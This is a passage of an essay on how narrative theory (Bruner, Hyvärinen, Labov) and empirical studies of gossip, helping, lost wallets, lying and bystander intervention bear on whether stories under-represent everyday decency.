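To resolve the contradiction, Hyvärinen favours an idea from the narratologist David Herman, who describes knowledge of the normal as a stock of cultural scripts. A script gives events in order, but not as part of any particular occasion, and none of them is surprising. Stories use scripts and depart from them. Hyvärinen also recommends giving up the idea that all narratives share one structure, because conversational stories vary so much and experimental fiction varies even more. But scripts alone are enough to remove the contradiction, and Bruner had already written about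 them.

In *"Life as Narrative" Revisited*, Hyvärinen (2008) had already drawn the same distinction against writers who say that people live out stories. The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, for instance, held that everyone lives out narratives and understands their own life through them. Hyvärinen replies that people can be said to live out only the canonical part, the script, and that they tell actual stories because events did not follow it. The pharmacist followed a script for most of her day, and at dinner she told her family about the few minutes when it failed.

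The repair affects what someone can learn from stories. If people stored normal life as stories, a reader could learn what normal life is like by reading enough of them. But if people store it as scripts, tellers will mostly assume that their listeners already know the scripts, and a reader who doesn't will have to infer each one from the ways characters depart from it.

A bare script also leaves out part of what Bruner meant by the canonical. The restaurant script includes reading the menu and paying the bill, and most customers do both. A customer who skips the menu is probably a regular and wrongs nobody, but one who skips the bill is stealing. To represent routine decency, a script would also have to mark which steps people owe to each other.

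### What people expect and what they usually do

Bruner tended to treat what is usual and what is valued as the same thing. In *Acts of Meaning* he wrote that folk psychology focuses on "the expectable and/or the usual" and gives it authority. He later described the upset at the start of a story as a disruption of "the valued customary". What people value is often customary, like paying for groceries, but it need not be.

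Hyvärinen discusses a divorced woman from Catherine Kohler Riessman's research on how people talk about divorce. The woman said that she and her husband had stopped talking early in their marriage. He spent more and more time at work, and when he came home and she asked him to be with the children, he wanted to go upstairs and read a book. She didn't describe any particular evening. Hyvärinen explains that she was comparing years of evenings with what people expect of a marriage. He adds that silence might in time become the norm for such a household, and then the breach would be a husband who came home one day wanting to talk. If he asked how her day went, that would be worth telling someone about, though in most homes it is too ordinary to mention.

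An expectation can also be one person's private fear. Hyvärinen takes an example from Sonja Miettinen's interviews with bereaved daughters. One of them, Silja, described going to the hospital with her husband to say goodbye to her father, who had died. It mattered to her that everyone left them in total peace, and she listed who had not come in, including a priest, somebody from the funeral parlour and a doctor. Labov would have recognised the list as evaluation. Leaving a grieving family alone is routine decency, and Silja mentioned it because she had dreaded the opposite. Her account is good evidence of what she feared, but it doesn't show how often hospital staff intrude on families, and Hyvärinen's reading doesn't depend on how often they do.

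Bruner wrote that "a breach presupposes a norm". Polanyi makes the stronger claim that the teller must also describe the norm, and how much they need to describe depends on who is listening. For example, a farmer might leave boxes of eggs at her gate, with a price list and a tin for the money. If somebody empties the tin one night, she can tell her neighbour in a sentence. A visitor from the city would first need to hear that people take their eggs, put in the right money and even give themselves change from the tin, with nobody watching. The theft gives the farmer a reason to describe years of honesty that she would otherwise never have mentioned.

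Most stories are told among people who already know the norm, and Hyvärinen remarks that everyday storytellers very rarely describe the canonical in any detail. But a stranger who overheard the farmer could infer that most people pay for their eggs, because the farmer would have given up long ago if they didn't.

Other norms can persist even when people often break them. A driver who grumbles about a speeding fine shows that the road has a speed limit, but most drivers there may exceed it every day.

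## Stories in which little goes wrong

Families ask each other every evening about days when everything went as it should, and a few novelists have written whole books about such days. Yet if a story needs a broken expectation, as Bruner held, people should have little to tell about these days.

### Reporting an ordinary day

In *On doing "being ordinary"*, Sacks (1985) told students that being ordinary takes work. Schegloff, in his *Introduction to Sacks Lectures on Conversation Volume 2*, explains that Sacks treated the normal and the mundane as things people achieve. When people get home and are asked about their day, they usually say that nothing much happened. They would sound odd if they described the different greens of the grass beside the freeway.

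People do much the same with alarming events. Sacks quoted an airline passenger who saw a man holding a gun to a stewardess's back and at first thought he was showing it to her, when in fact he was hijacking the plane. Jefferson (2004), in *At first I thought*, called this wording "a normalizing device for extraordinary events". It suggests that tellers reveal what they had expected as well as making an event sound rare. The passenger's first guess was wrong, but only someone who took other passengers to be harmless would have made it. A reader could learn more about how people normally behave on planes from that guess than from the hijacking.

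Sacks also discussed a woman who phoned a friend about a commotion she had seen outside Bullock's, the department store where the friend worked. It was news because it had happened that day and the two women talked daily. In the caller's version, the police were part of the reassuring background because they were taking care of the trouble, but Sacks suggested that residents of the "ghetto" might have seen the police as causing it.

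Ochs and Capps placed conversational stories between two poles. The Living Handbook of Narratology describes one pole as the kind of story Labov collected, with a single teller, a passive audience and a clear point. At the other pole, several people build a moderately tellable story together while doing something else, and they may never settle what happened or who was in the right. The story's point may emerge only as they tell it.

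Suppose the pharmacist asks her son about school and he says it was fine. His sister adds that he gave half his lunch to a boy who had none. Their father asks whether the boy often comes without lunch, and the family begins to wonder what is going on at the boy's home. The son hadn't planned to mention sharing his lunch, and it came up only because three other people were interested. Sacks thought people learn to treat some things as tellable because others ask for them. Routine decency may therefore be easier to hear about at a dinner table, where people ask, than to find in print, where a writer has to guess what strangers want to know.

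### Gossip on tape

Recordings can show how much of what people say about each other is criticism. *UC Riverside study busts myths about gossip* (Warren, 2019) describes a study by the psychologists Megan Robbins and Alexander Karan, published as *Who Gossips and How in Everyday Life?* (2019). Their 467 participants wore a device that recorded about a tenth of their conversation. Research assistants counted any talk about an absent person as gossip. Of the 4,003 instances they found, 604 were negative, 376 were positive, and the rest, about three-quarters, were neutral. Warren writes that negative gossip was twice as common as positive, but the counts give a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

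Robbins told Sanford in *Do Tell!* that this is probably the broadest definition of gossip in use. By that definition, "Anna's picking up the children today" is gossip if Anna isn't in the room. The remark is neutral because the speaker passes no judgment on Anna, yet it reports that she is doing someone a favour. Neutral gossip may therefore include a good deal of routine decency that nobody praises, but it may also include selfish conduct, and the counts don't distinguish the two.

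Other methods give different proportions:

| Source | How researchers gathered the gossip | Neutral | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanford, on Robbins's recordings | Device worn in daily life | about 75% | about 15% | about 9% |
| *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* | Participants' own reports of 5,284 instances | 31.5% | 35.9% | 32.6% |
| *Capturing Workplace Gossip as Dynamic Conversational Events* | Observation of eight care-team meetings | 45.7% | 27.2% | 7% |

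The remaining fifth of the gossip in the care teams was ambiguous. The gap between the first two rows may arise because people forget neutral remarks, such as that Anna was picking up the children, but remember praising or criticizing her. It could also come from the ratings, since Robbins's assistants judged other people's words while the participants in the second study judged their own. In all three studies, negative gossip outnumbered positive, though only narrowly in people's own reports.

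Rarity may not explain the preference for negative gossip. In *How 'who someone is' and 'what they did' influences gossiping about them*, participants were slightly more willing to pass on negative information than positive, although they did not rate the negative events as less common. However, the study compared these with positive events that might also make good gossip, not with ordinary acts such as paying for shopping.

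These figures describe talk, much of which isn't storytelling. "She's moved to Leeds" reports a change but is hardly a story. The recordings therefore can't refute Bruner, who was writing about tales worth telling. They do suggest that someone who overheard everything people said about each other would form a milder view of them than someone who heard only their best stories.

### Narratives without a plot

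Fludernik challenges Bruner more directly by denying that a narrative needs a plot. Her *Towards a 'Natural' Narratology* (1996) defines narrative by what she calls experientiality, the evocation of what it is like for somebody to live through something. Hyvärinen contrasts this with Bruner's view that a narrative's main property is its sequence of events. Julian Barnes's novel *The Sense of an Ending* opens with a list of things the narrator remembers "in no particular order", including a shiny inner wrist and the steam from a wet sink when somebody tosses a hot frying pan into it. Nothing in the list goes wrong, and a reader can't yet tell how its items are connected. For Fludernik, the list can still be a narrative because someone is remembering them.

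Fludernik's theory makes room for uneventful stories, but it doesn't fully explain why people tell them. She says that people retell an experience because it was memorable, funny, scary or exciting. Hyvärinen asks what made it so, and traces the answer to what the person had expected. The frying pan may matter to Barnes's narrator because of something that happened later. Fludernik has shown that a narrative can do without a plot, but she hasn't ruled out that it needs something unexpected.

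In a habitual narrative, a teller describes once what happened many times, as Riessman's divorced woman did when she described years of silent evenings. She was complaining, but the same form can describe good conduct. If the pharmacist says, "Whenever I was ill, Joan used to cover for me," she reports perhaps twenty favours in one sentence. Someone who counted only separate incidents would miss most of them. Habitual sentences are unusually useful for learning how often something happens, because "whenever" and "used to" roughly indicate frequency.

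People also tell stories about the near future. Alexandra Georgakopoulou found that these were by far the most common stories in one group's conversations. Friends planning an evening may decide who will bring the car and who will wait for whom outside the cinema, and they assume that everyone will turn up. Hyvärinen observes that such stories hardly ever include a crisis, because their tellers are trying to prevent one. He is unsure whether they are stories or just plans told in chronological order. If they are stories, they are a large exception to Bruner's rule in daily talk, one in which people take each other's reliability for granted.

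Hypothetical narratives, such as Silja's list of the people who did not disturb her, are weaker exceptions, because the trouble the teller had feared is what makes them worth telling.

In *Neonarrative* (2005), the literary scholar Robyn Warhol distinguished four reasons for leaving something out of a narrative: it may be too normal to need telling, too overwhelming to put into words, too painful or shameful to mention, or contrary to the conventions of the genre. She called the first kind "the subnarratable", and it covers what these tellers usually omit, such as paying for tablets. But an honest act might also go untold because thriller writers have no customary place for it, which would make it an omission of the fourth kind. Warhol was interested in how genres change when writers begin to tell what their predecessors left out, which can include the normal as well as the forbidden.

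### Novels about nothing

Some writers have advertised that they have nothing to tell. Kukkonen's *Problems of Tellability in German Eighteenth-Century Criticism and Novel-Writing* discusses a novel that Maria Anna Sagar published in 1774 as *Karoline's Diary, without extraordinary events, or just about none at all*. In her preface, Sagar suggests that a woman from provincial Bohemia may really have nothing interesting to say, or that the title may be a trick to make readers wonder how she will fill three hundred pages.

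Sagar fills many pages with extraordinary events. Karoline describes her feelings as her wedding approaches in letters to her sister and her writing master. But she also tells them about her friend Eleonora, who was abducted and is now staying with a mysterious duchess for protection from a rakish duke. The duchess tells her own story of an unhappy marriage and a lost son. Sagar seems either to have doubted that an approaching wedding could hold readers by itself or to have been making fun of novels that relied on characters like the duchess.

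Ryan's remark that high literature "often prefers to make art out of the not-tellable" needs similar caution. Her example is Gustave Flaubert, who claimed that *Madame Bovary* was a novel about nothing. Its heroine has two love affairs, ruins her husband with secret debts and poisons herself with arsenic. Flaubert may have found his subject ordinary, but these events are tellable, since neighbours would have talked about them for years.

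George Eliot's *Middlemarch* (1871–72) is a better test, because it ends by praising people whose goodness nobody recorded. Dorothea Brooke wants to do great good. She marries an elderly scholar who disappoints her, and after his death she gives up his fortune to marry someone else. In the last sentence, Eliot writes that the growing good of the world depends partly on "unhistoric acts". She adds that things are better for her readers than they might have been, and that this is "half owing" to people who lived faithfully in obscurity and whose graves nobody visits.

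"Half owing" is a rough claim about how much ordinary goodness there is and what it achieves, and a plot could hardly have conveyed it. Eliot asserts it without describing any of the acts. The kindnesses she does describe at length are difficult ones. When the banker Bulstrode is disgraced, his wife locks herself in her room, takes off her ornaments, puts on a plain black gown and goes down to sit with him. Dorothea finds the man she loves in what looks like an intimate scene with Rosamond Lydgate, spends a wretched night, and goes back the next morning to help Rosamond with her marriage. These scenes hold attention because each woman could easily have stayed away. Ryan's theory of unrealised possibilities explains them well, but they depend on a good deal having already gone wrong.

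Eliot also tried to explain why ordinary life moves people so little. When Dorothea cries on her honeymoon in Rome, Eliot remarks that "we do not expect people to be deeply moved by what is not unusual". She then suggests that having a keen feeling for all ordinary life would be like hearing the grass grow, and that we would die of the roar. On this view, ordinary life is full of material for stories, but people ignore most of it because they could not bear to notice it all.

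Nicholson Baker's *The Mezzanine* (1988) comes much closer to being a book in which nothing goes wrong. An office worker rides an escalator at the end of his lunch hour, carrying a new pair of shoelaces. His old laces snapped a day apart, and he wonders how they could wear out so nearly together. He also thinks about drinking straws, paper towels and the etiquette of meeting colleagues in corridors. People sign a get-well poster and exchange small courtesies, and Baker gives these about as much attention as he gives a stapler.

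The broken lace is an unexpected event, so Bruner could say the novel fits his theory. But few people would read a whole book to find out about a shoelace. Readers keep going because Baker describes exactly what they have often seen and never thought about. The Swiss critic Johann Jakob Breitinger noticed this effect in 1740. As Kukkonen explains, he thought that an artistic copy can draw attention to things people would ignore in reality. Baker's way of telling the story is far more unusual than the way his office worker spends his lunch hour. Hyvärinen makes a similar point about deliberately boring stories, which break expectations about how a story is told.

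### A turn without a fight

Popular writing guides often present the Japanese form *kishōtenketsu* as proof that a plot doesn't need conflict. The name joins the words for its four parts: introduction (*ki*), development (*shō*), turn (*ten*) and conclusion (*ketsu*). The pattern goes back to four-line Chinese poems, and Japanese teachers often illustrate it with a short verse about the daughters of a thread merchant. The first line introduces the daughters, and the second gives their ages. In the third, warlords kill their enemies with bows and arrows, and in the fourth, the daughters kill with their eyes.

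Nobody in the verse quarrels, and nobody keeps the daughters from anything they want. The warlords are there only for comparison. A listener pays attention because the third line seems to belong to another poem, and the pleasure comes when the fourth line connects it to the rest. The verse still relies on a surprise, since without the turn it would only describe a shopkeeper's family.

Scholars have made more modest claims for the form than the writing guides do. The linguist John Hinds used it in the 1980s to explain how Japanese writers organise essays, relying heavily on a single newspaper column. Ryuko Kubota objected in 1997 that one column was a poor basis for generalising about Japanese prose, and that Japanese experts disagree about what the four parts mean. David Cahill argued in 2003 that the turn need not be an abrupt change of subject and may develop the same subject in another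 way. Much of this debate concerns essays, and none of it supports the idea that East Asian storytellers avoid conflict. The form prescribes where a turn should come, but the turn can be a murder or a pretty girl's glance.

### Is goodness dull?

Even if stories can do without conflict, goodness may be a poor subject for them. One reason comes from Aristotle, who argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people can go wrong in many ways but right in only one. A colleague who has promised to cover the counter at lunch can oversleep, lie, turn up drunk or rob the till, but to keep her promise she has to stand at the counter. If Aristotle is right, writers who want variety will find more of it in broken promises than in kept ones.

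The French philosopher Simone Weil thought that goodness was dull only in fiction. In *Gravity and Grace* (1947), a selection from her notebooks, she wrote that real good is always new and marvellous while imaginary good is boring, and that evil is romantic and varied in the imagination but monotonous and boring in reality. She concluded that imaginative literature is boring, immoral, or a mixture of both unless a writer of genius brings it over to the side of reality.

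Weil's contrast fits some experiences better than others. People who have been ill may remember a nurse's patience as marvellous, though it would make a dull chapter in a novel. But being treated with ordinary honesty is rarely intoxicating, and most of the pharmacist's customers gave her no such feeling when they paid. Weil also offers no evidence that the difference comes from imagination itself rather than from the kinds of story writers have learned to write.

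The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin's essay "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction" (1986) begins by suggesting that one of the first human tools was a container for carrying food home, rather than a weapon. She said that early people lived mostly on what they gathered, but the mammoth hunters came back with the exciting story, which had action and a hero. In her account, later writers learned from it to think of a story as an arrow flying straight to its target. She proposed that a novel is more like a bag, which holds people and things in relation to one another. The bag can hold conflict too, but she thought it absurd to reduce narrative to conflict.

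Le Guin admits that it is hard to tell a gripping tale about getting one wild oat out of its husk, and then another. The hunters' story was easier to make gripping because they had risked their lives for something rare, which, according to Labov's theory, is what an audience will want to hear about. Their advantage did not come from literary convention, but convention can increase it. Once audiences have learned to expect a mammoth, a writer who offers them oats has to work harder.

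The strongest evidence that decency is not naturally dull is that the same act can be tedious in one place and unforgettable in another. Primo Levi, whose memoir of Auschwitz Hyvärinen discusses, reports that in the camp's slang "tomorrow morning" meant "never". Prisoners could not rely on ordinary expectations. Levi also describes Lorenzo, an Italian civilian worker who brought him bread and leftover soup every day for six months and wanted nothing in return. Sharing food with a hungry man would be a minor courtesy in a works canteen, but in Auschwitz it was dangerous and rare. Levi credited Lorenzo with keeping him alive, partly by reminding him that a decent world still existed outside. Giving someone bread and soup became worth telling because the decency people normally expect had disappeared.

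That example also limits Le Guin's case. The story of Lorenzo is about goodness, but readers need the setting of Auschwitz to see why that goodness matters. Where everyone can expect to eat, a writer has to make a shared lunch interesting in some other way, as Baker does when he writes about shoelaces.

### What these cases refute

A story doesn't have to turn on conflict or wrongdoing. The verse about the merchant's daughters has a turn but no opponent, and curiosity and close description sustain *The Mezzanine*. One clear counterexample is enough to establish this, but it can't show how common such stories are.

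Stories do contain decency, in the habits people describe, the plans they make together and Mrs Bulstrode's walk downstairs. But it tends to appear in passing or when it is difficult, and a reader could finish *Middlemarch* without seeing one of the unhistoric acts that Eliot credits with so much. Researchers have tried to answer the separate question of how often characters help each other by counting acts of help on television.

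The claim that stories need some departure from the expected can accommodate Baker's novel, but only if an unusual way of telling counts as a departure. If the idea is stretched that far, there may be no interesting story that could contradict it. The claim is more useful as a prediction about what people volunteer. A teller who has no special gift and hasn't been asked will usually need something unexpected to have happened. Families who ask about each other's day and novelists who can make a lunch hour absorbing don't need the unexpected, but most accounts of ordinary decency have neither a listener who asked nor a gifted teller.

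## Kindness and honesty counted on television and in daily life

Smith, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Altruism on American television*, analysed a representative sample of 2,227 programmes from 18 channels and found people helping or sharing in 73% of the programmes, at an average rate of 2.92 acts an hour. Adult white men were the most likely to do the helping, and many of the acts were funny, realistic or rewarded. Children's cable channels had the highest rate, at 4.02 acts an hour, and the largest share of programmes with at least one act.

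Someone who knew people only from American television would therefore see them help each other several times an evening, and could hardly conclude that nobody is kind. But more than a quarter of the programmes contained no help. The average also combines genres, so the figures for family comedies and police dramas, for example, may differ widely. And the ratio of good conduct to bad can't be worked out from a count of kind acts alone.

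### Help beyond the call of duty

These figures depend on which acts the coders counted. Smith, Bresnahan and Smith (2011), in *Application of the Altruistic Behavior Coding Scheme to Cross-Cultural Contexts*, explain the rules that two of them had helped to develop for American television. An act had to be legal and intended to benefit someone "beyond simple sociability or duties associated with role", such as family or work duties. A doctor's operation on a child would not count, because it is part of her job, but it would count if she came back hours later to read to the child, who was still unconscious. A father's hug when his daughter left for college would count if he had never shown her any affection before, though presumably not if he was usually affectionate.

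The rules exclude nearly everything that made the pharmacist's day go smoothly. About two hundred people behaved well, but a coder would have recorded at most one kind act. Her customers paid, which is neither helping nor sharing. Her colleague covered the counter and the doctor took her call about the prescription, but both were doing their jobs. Bringing back the wrong bag might have counted, though a strict coder could have decided that the customer was just returning what wasn't his.

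The television figures are therefore mainly a count of good conduct that goes further than people expect, though it didn't have to be heroic. Smith and colleagues built four definitions of altruism from the same codes. The broadest included any helping or sharing that met the basic rule. The strictest also required the helper to act mainly out of concern for the other person, feel empathy, bear some cost, do real good, and be free to walk away without blame. The researchers compared acts that met this definition to the work of hospice volunteers and the courage of people who hid Jews from the Nazis. The 2006 figures cover helping and sharing in general, so they probably correspond to the broadest definition, under which lending a stranger an umbrella could have counted.

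Labov and Bruner would expect stories to include this sort of kindness, because it departs from what people take for granted. The coders did not record how often characters pay for things, wait their turn or keep their word. The 73% figure is therefore good evidence that stories don't leave out kindness, but almost no evidence about routine decency.

Communities also differ in which kind acts they expect of people. One of the researchers had a wealthy Filipino friend who owned optical shops. He gave jobs to many relatives from the provinces, opened more shops as more of them arrived, and let them live in his house. An American coder would call this altruism, but in the Philippines he was meeting an obligation to his extended family. He also paid for all of those relatives to go to college, which was altruistic even by Filipino standards because nobody expected it of him. Most people learned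 of it only when the relatives met at his funeral. An American coder and a Filipino coder would therefore count different numbers of altruistic acts in a television drama about his life.

Characters' motives on television also vary with the age of the audience. *The Importance of Altruistic Versus Egoistic Motivations* (2017) analyses scenes from programmes popular with children and teenagers in which a character's motives conflict. In programmes popular with children aged two to five, characters tended to act on altruistic motives, especially care for others. In those popular with older children, they leaned towards motives that the researchers classed as egoistic, such as becoming good at something or gaining independence. These motives aren't necessarily bad, since a teenager who skips a friend's party to practise the drums is doing nothing wrong.

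### Somebody passes the knife

A screenwriter has little reason to show one cook passing another a knife, but some linguists have counted such moments in real kitchens. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) draws on 41 hours of video of more than 350 people going about daily life at home or in their villages. The people spoke eight languages: English, Italian, Polish, Russian, Lao, Siwu in Ghana, Cha'palaa in Ecuador and Murrinhpatha in northern Australia. The researchers noted each time someone asked for immediate help with something small or visibly needed it, for example because a light switch was out of reach.

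They found 1,100 of these occasions, or one every 2.3 minutes. In the 950 cases they used to compare responses, the other person helped 752 times (about 79%), refused 90 times and ignored the request 108 times. People were as likely to get help from friends and neighbours as from relatives.

Some groups made requests much more often than others, mostly because of what they were doing. People who were cooking, cleaning or mending something together needed help every 1.7 minutes on average, while people who were just talking needed it every 7.7 minutes. Once the researchers allowed for the activity and the number of people present, language and culture made no significant difference to how often people made requests.

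Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often than average, though they rarely refused outright and usually helped. Joe Blythe, one of the researchers, has speculated that ignoring people may be a customary way to deal with "humbug", the local word for persistent demands for goods and favours. Staying silent may seem rude to an outsider but be a polite way to avoid saying no.

In most of the languages, people usually helped without saying anything, since handing someone a knife needs no explanation. When they refused, they nearly always spoke and normally gave a reason, such as that they were still using the knife. Of the 75 refusals that the researchers could classify as spoken or silent, only two were silent. A transcript of these conversations would therefore preserve almost every refusal but lose much of the help. The imbalance that Grice and Bruner describe in stories already exists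 in daily life before anyone tells a story.

English and Italian speakers were more inclined to say something like "sure" as they helped, so a transcript of their conversations would lose less.

People may be more helpful on camera, although the researchers, who had spent a long time in these communities, saw no sign that anyone was performing. A more important limit is that people choose what to ask for and whom to ask. Someone who needs a towel will ask the person standing next to the towels, not the one with both hands in the dough. The 79% is how often people grant small requests that others think reasonable to make. Granting these is a large part of routine decency, but the figure can't predict what people would do if a stranger asked for a loan. Children also seem to help one another dependably, though in different ways, according to *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*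 (Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026).

### Wallets over the counter

Honesty is harder to film than helping, because a dishonest person tries not to be seen. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, avoided this problem by giving people a chance to be dishonest. Their assistants took 17,303 wallets into banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, the assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet round the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and hurried out.

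Each wallet was a transparent card case, so the employee could see its contents without opening it. It held a key, a shopping list in the local language and three business cards with the owner's name and e-mail address. Some wallets also held the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers had invented the owners, and they waited a hundred days to see which employees would e-mail the addresses on the cards.

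Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tested wallets holding $94.15, employees reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger. The researchers collected some of the reported wallets and got back more than 98% of the money.

Concern for the owner explains part of this. In the same three countries, employees were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which was useless to anyone but the owner. In surveys, people also said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to be part of the explanation, because neither security cameras nor onlookers made a meaningful difference.

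A reporting rate of 40% may understate how honest the employees were. An employee who never wrote to the owner may not have stolen anything, since the wallet held only a key, a list and some cards. She may have put it in a drawer and expected him to come back for it, or meant to write to him and forgotten.

This weakness matters most when comparing countries, whose reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%. Switzerland and Norway ranked as the most honest and China and Morocco as the least, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. But people in some countries rarely e-mail strangers. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether the owner could recover the wallet. Employees again sent few e-mails, but many more of them had kept the wallet safe. The original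 ranking therefore partly reflects how people in each country return things, and it would be unfair to assume that everyone who didn't report a wallet stole it.

Other features of the experiment could have made people look more honest than they are. The employee had just watched someone hand in a wallet he could have kept, and Ethics Unwrapped suggests that his example may have influenced her. Dealing with lost property may also have been part of her job. Scientific American pointed out that the study can't show what passers-by do with a wallet they find on the street.

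### Who tells the lies

Telling the truth is also part of routine decency. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked a thousand American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty per cent said they had told none, and almost half of the reported lies came from 5 per cent of the people.

The 60% is less reliable than a count from a recording, because people who lie a lot might also lie to a pollster, and others may have forgotten the small lies they told to be polite. But most people said they had lied less than the average and a few said they had lied far more, so an average number of lies per person would describe almost nobody.

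Stories can also make lying seem more common than it is when a few people tell most of the lies. An office of twenty people may have one habitual liar, who falsely claims to have played tennis for his country. The other nineteen may each tell their families about him. Even if all nineteen stories are true, someone who took each to be about a different person would think the office had nineteen liars.

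### Who steps in

One of the best-known stories in psychology is about people who failed to help. After Kitty Genovese's murder in New York in 1964, newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour and done nothing. Researchers have since questioned that account, but it led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to run experiments, which suggested that a person is less likely to help in an emergency if others are present. Many textbooks still introduce the finding with the murder.

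A victim cares more about whether anyone at all will help. For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied street camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, in the north of England. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence, and the researchers left out clips in which the police were there from the start. At least one bystander stepped in to help in 90.9% of the conflicts. The rate did not differ significantly between the three cities, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town.

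An average conflict had about sixteen bystanders, and fewer than four of them did anything to help, so it would be wrong to conclude that nine people in ten would step in. Still, each extra bystander raised the odds of somebody helping by about 10%. Darley and Latané may well be right that a crowd makes each person less willing to act, but the victim needs only one or two people to help.

The researchers defined help as anything that might calm the conflict or comfort a victim, including a soothing gesture or a hand on someone's arm. PsyPost reports that they were concerned this definition may be too generous. They also treated everyone except the two people who began the conflict as a bystander, so some of the decent behaviour they counted probably came from friends dragging a drunk companion away, not from strangers. The cameras covered city centres with many bars and clubs, where bystanders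 may have been drinking too, so the results may not hold for a quiet suburb in the afternoon.

Earlier researchers had found much less help when they relied on written records or observers. One study of official files on assaults found that bystanders had tried to mediate in only 10.8% of cases, although a later study of police files found some intervention in 73.8%. Observers in bars saw bystanders try to calm things down in 26% to 40% of incidents. These studies covered different incidents and used different definitions, so the gaps between them don't measure what the files left out. But Philpot and colleagues argue that files and observers miss a lot in a chaotic fight. A police officer writing up an assault needs to record who hit whom, and has less reason to mention a bystander who put a hand on somebody's shoulder.

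Strangers help less often when little is at stake. In *Caring and sharing*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2025) cite a study of everyday help, such as picking up dropped papers, in 24 American cities. People helped 53% of the time in 1994 and 49% of the time in 2005. They were less likely to help in larger, denser or poorer cities. Somebody who drops papers usually has only a few passers-by to rely on, and can pick them up without help.

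### Why the figures don't line up

Rossi and colleagues recorded 752 acts of help in about 41 hours, or roughly eighteen an hour, against fewer than three an hour on television. If the two rates were comparable, they would suggest that life contains about six times as much kindness as television does.

The calculation is wrong because the two groups of researchers counted almost entirely different acts. The television coders were supposed to ignore "simple sociability", such as passing a knife to someone who is cooking, and a man spending his savings on a neighbour's operation would not have appeared in the kitchen recordings. The hours are not comparable either, because an hour of television may cover several weeks and thirty characters and omit most routine chores, while an hour of the recordings covers an hour in the lives of a few people who were together the whole time.

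| Conduct | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping and sharing on American television | Acts in each hour of programming | 2.92 an hour |
| Small requests among people who know each other | Responses to requests | 79% helped |
| Returning lost wallets | Wallets that led to an e-mail | 40% without money, 51% with money |
| Lying by American adults | People's own reports for one day | 60% reported no lies |
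| Helping in public conflicts | Conflicts in which anyone helped | 91% |

The television figure is the only one in the table without a known number of opportunities, because the coders didn't count the occasions when a character could have helped but did not. It therefore can't serve as a base rate. A drama with three kind acts an hour might show people who helped at every opportunity or people who ignored fifty others. Estimating real behaviour from stories requires a rate per occasion for both stories and real life.

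Researchers could get a comparable figure for television by coding a comedy series the way Rossi and colleagues coded interactions in kitchens, noting each time a character asks for something small and whether anybody provides it. They could compare the result with the 79%, though a writer might cut most of the requests that go smoothly. A lower share in the series would then reflect which requests the writer found worth keeping.

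The real-life figures can't be compared directly with each other either. The 91% is a rate for whole crowds, so it can't show that individuals are more willing to break up a fight than to pass a knife. The wallet figures measure whether an employee wrote an e-mail, and the lying figures measure what people chose to admit. Averaging them would not produce a general rate of human decency. They do show that several kinds of good conduct are common enough to be dull, and that others, such as writing to the owner of an empty wallet, are less common than one might hope.

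### What people expect of strangers

Researchers have also used lost wallets to compare what people do with what others expect them to do. In a Toronto survey, people's estimates of the chances of getting back a lost wallet found by a stranger implied a return rate of 23%. When experimenters then dropped wallets in the city, finders returned over 80% of them. Helliwell and colleagues also describe an experiment in 20 North American cities in which finders returned two-thirds of 200 wallets, about twice the rate that Americans had expected in a 2019 poll. In the 40 countries that Cohn and colleagues studied, the actual rate was 1.8 times the expected one.

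The comparison for the 40 countries is the weakest because the poll asked about a wallet found by a stranger, while the experimenters gave theirs to employees at a counter. The Toronto and North American experiments are closer to what people had in mind. Even there, "unlikely" is not a percentage, so the size of the gap between expected and actual returns depends on how researchers convert such answers into numbers. Still, no reasonable conversion seems likely to close a gap as wide as Toronto's.

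People are not always too pessimistic, though. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict how many wallets American employees would report, and offered cash for the most accurate guesses. The table compares their average guesses, and those of 279 leading academic economists, with the combined results from the United States, Britain and Poland.

| Money in the wallet | General public's guess | Economists' guess | Employees who reported it |
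|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 69% | 46% |
| $13.45 | 65% | 69% | 61% |
| $94.15 | 55% | 66% | 72% |

The guesses covered only the United States, so the comparison is rough, but the public seems to have greatly overestimated how often people would return empty wallets and underestimated how often they would return full ones. The public expected temptation to make people less honest, but it made them more honest. The researchers concluded that their forecasters exaggerated the role of narrow self-interest. Economists, whose classic models assume self-interest, also wrongly predicted a decline, but only a small one.

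The forecasters knew that an honest-looking man would hand the wallet to an employee, and they had time to think about what she would do. People in the poll imagined losing their own wallet, which anyone might pick up. These differences may explain why the two groups' expectations of honesty were so far apart. People underrate how well others resist temptation, at least with wallets, but they may overrate how much trouble others will take over a stranger's shopping list.

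Stories could partly explain the pessimism. A stolen wallet makes a better story than a returned one, and someone who has heard ten stories about stolen wallets may think that most finders are thieves. But the people of Toronto had also dealt with strangers all their lives. They had bought things from them, asked them for directions and probably left a bag with one. They still misjudged people's honesty badly, so a bad estimate doesn't by itself show that someone has relied too much on stories.

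This pessimism may have other causes. Most people rarely lose a wallet, so they have much less direct experience to go on than they do with requests for a knife or a towel. They may also prefer to expect the worst, since someone who counts on getting a wallet back may be slow to cancel the cards. The forecasters' mistake about money seems to reflect a mistaken theory of human nature, which they could have picked up from stories, an economics class or their parents. The human writing used to train a language model would contain this pessimism as directly stated opinion as well as in stories.

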